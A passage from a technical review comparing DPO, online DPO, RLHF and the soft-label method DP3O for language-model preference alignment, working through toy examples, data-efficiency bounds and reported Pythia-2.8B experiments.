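| **The reward model cannot represent the true reward** | DPO reaches the target, and RLHF may do worse | RLHF and DPO tie if they can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

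In the bottom-right case, online DPO can beat both methods even when they tie. But online DPO in this analysis receives true preference labels for its new responses, so it gains information that it would not get from the labels of a reward model trained on the old pairs.

The top-right case matters most for the forward-KL argument, because Ji and colleagues also assume that the policy cannot represent its target. Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses to prove that DPO can fail in this case. A and B have the same positive reward, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, x, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(x/2), exp(−x/2) and 1. It can therefore make C unlikely only by favouring A over B or B over A.

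Offline DPO leaves x at zero for any reward and any β. The comparisons of A with C and of B with C pull x in opposite directions, and the comparison of A with B pulls it back to zero. Under RLHF, the optimal x is nonzero when β is small enough, because concentrating probability on either good response, A or B, avoids the bad one, C.

Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO does not always fix this. Their example uses a reward of 12, β = 1 and x between −4 and 4. The outcome is different with a reward of 1, β = 0.1 and no limit on x.

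| Method | Reward of 12, β = 1 | Reward of 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | One third on each response | One third on each response |
| Online DPO | One third on each response | Over 99% on either A or B |
| RLHF | 87% on either A or B | Over 99% on either A or B |

With the smaller reward, online DPO amplifies any slight imbalance between A and B and ends up close to RLHF's solution. In this case, its average update roughly follows the gradient of J. With a reward of 12, the logistic loss is so flat that it barely differs from one large reward gap to another, and the approximation breaks down. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that online DPO can depart from J when rewards are large. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, reinforcement learning had a bigger advantage over online DPO at larger reward scales.

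In both columns, offline DPO gives the same policy as a forward-KL fit to the target, and RLHF gives the reverse-KL fit. But the gap between DPO and RLHF has a different cause in each column, so this match is not strong evidence for the KL explanation. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, training on the policy's own samples changes the result. Reversing the KL in the many-response version of DPO's loss, at DPO's usual setting of τ = β, would still leave the policy uniform. With a reward of 12, reversing the KL changes the result and on-policy sampling does not.

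In this example, the KL direction starts to matter at DPO's setting when the reward gap reaches about 3, which means that people would prefer A to C 95% of the time. With a gap of 12, they would choose C about six times in a million. Limited capacity can therefore make the KL direction matter, but only when preferences are fairly one-sided.

DPO does better in the bottom-left case, where the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The reward model's best fit gives all three the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO reaches the target.

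### Sparse rewards and limited data

Shi and colleagues also show that a reward model can learn from fewer preference pairs than a DPO policy, even when both can represent the right answer. In their example, the policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can use this sparsity, but the policy's probability for the first token must also account for the second tokens that could follow, so it can depend on all d features.

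With n pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of order √(k log d / n), ignoring some logarithmic factors, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. The number of pairs needed to reach a given error therefore grows at most in proportion to k log d for the reward model, and at least in proportion to d for DPO. If k = 10 and d = 10,000, k log d is about 92.

In this example, learning to judge responses takes less data than learning to write them, but the advantage depends on the method and the amount of data. The reward model is trained with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, and ordinary reward models are not. DPO's bound also falls faster as n grows. Ignoring constants, it drops below the reward model's at about a million pairs, and beyond that the result no longer guarantees the reward model an advantage. A different estimator keeps the advantage at any n, but it may take too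 much computation to solve.

In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models also learned preferences more efficiently than DPO did. These experiments used a model with only 774 million parameters.

### Soft labels without new responses

If the reward model is useful because it judges better, an offline method should be able to use those judgements too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, test this with a method called DP3O. They first train a separate preference model on the recorded pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. For each pair, the preference model then estimates the probability p̂ that the preferred response is better. DP3O replaces DPO's hard label of 1 with the soft label

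s = α + (1 − α) p̂,

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. The weight on each pair's update becomes s − σ(m) instead of 1 − σ(m). If the preference model considers a pair nearly even, the policy stops widening the margin much sooner.

The main comparison used Pythia-2.8B and dialogue prompts from Anthropic's HH data. A larger "golden" reward model labelled the original pairs and judged the results. In each of iterative DPO's three rounds, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the preference model selected the best and worst. One variant used the policy's implicit reward to select them instead. The table gives each method's average win rate against the starting model's responses and the preferred responses in the data.

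| | Without a separate preference model | With a separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded responses only** | DPO: 63.3% | DP3O: 68.0% |
| **New responses** | Iterative DPO: 66.8% | Iterative DPO: 72.7%; iterative DP3O: 74.3% |

Without any new responses, soft labels closed half of the 9.4-point gap between DPO and standard iterative DPO, but only about a third of the gap in the golden model's average reward. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which overstates its performance in this experiment.

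Softer labels alone do not explain the gain. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO, and results also fell when the soft labels came from DPO's implicit reward instead of the preference model. But the preference model's learning rate was ten times the policy's, so the second comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's form.

Another experiment suggests why the two kinds of model learn differently. Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the training pairs, then trained DPO and a separate preference model on them with the same learning rate and underlying network. DPO memorized nearly all the labels, while the preference model stayed near chance. They conclude that DPO can fit a richer set of functions. However, the preference model might have memorized the labels with more than three passes through the data. Still, the result supports the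 idea that a separate model is less likely to learn noise.

### What remains for on-policy sampling

New responses also helped in these experiments, adding 3.5 points when pairs were chosen using the policy's own implicit reward and 6.3 points when both methods used soft labels from the preference model. But each new pair was the best and worst of eight responses, so some of this gain may come from better preferred responses or greater contrast within pairs.

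Tang et al. and Lanchantin et al. kept the labelling method fixed in their experiments, and it still mattered when the responses were generated. A separate reward model cannot explain that effect either.

A reward model and on-policy sampling may also work better together, because DP3O can apply the preference model only to recorded responses, while sampling produces new ones for the model to evaluate.

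How much those samples help depends on how accurate the labels are. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the original labels, DP3O averaged 59.6% and iterative DPO 54.4%, so training on new responses no longer had the advantage. With 45% reversed, ordinary DPO still beat the starting model 52% of the time, but iterative DPO only 17%.
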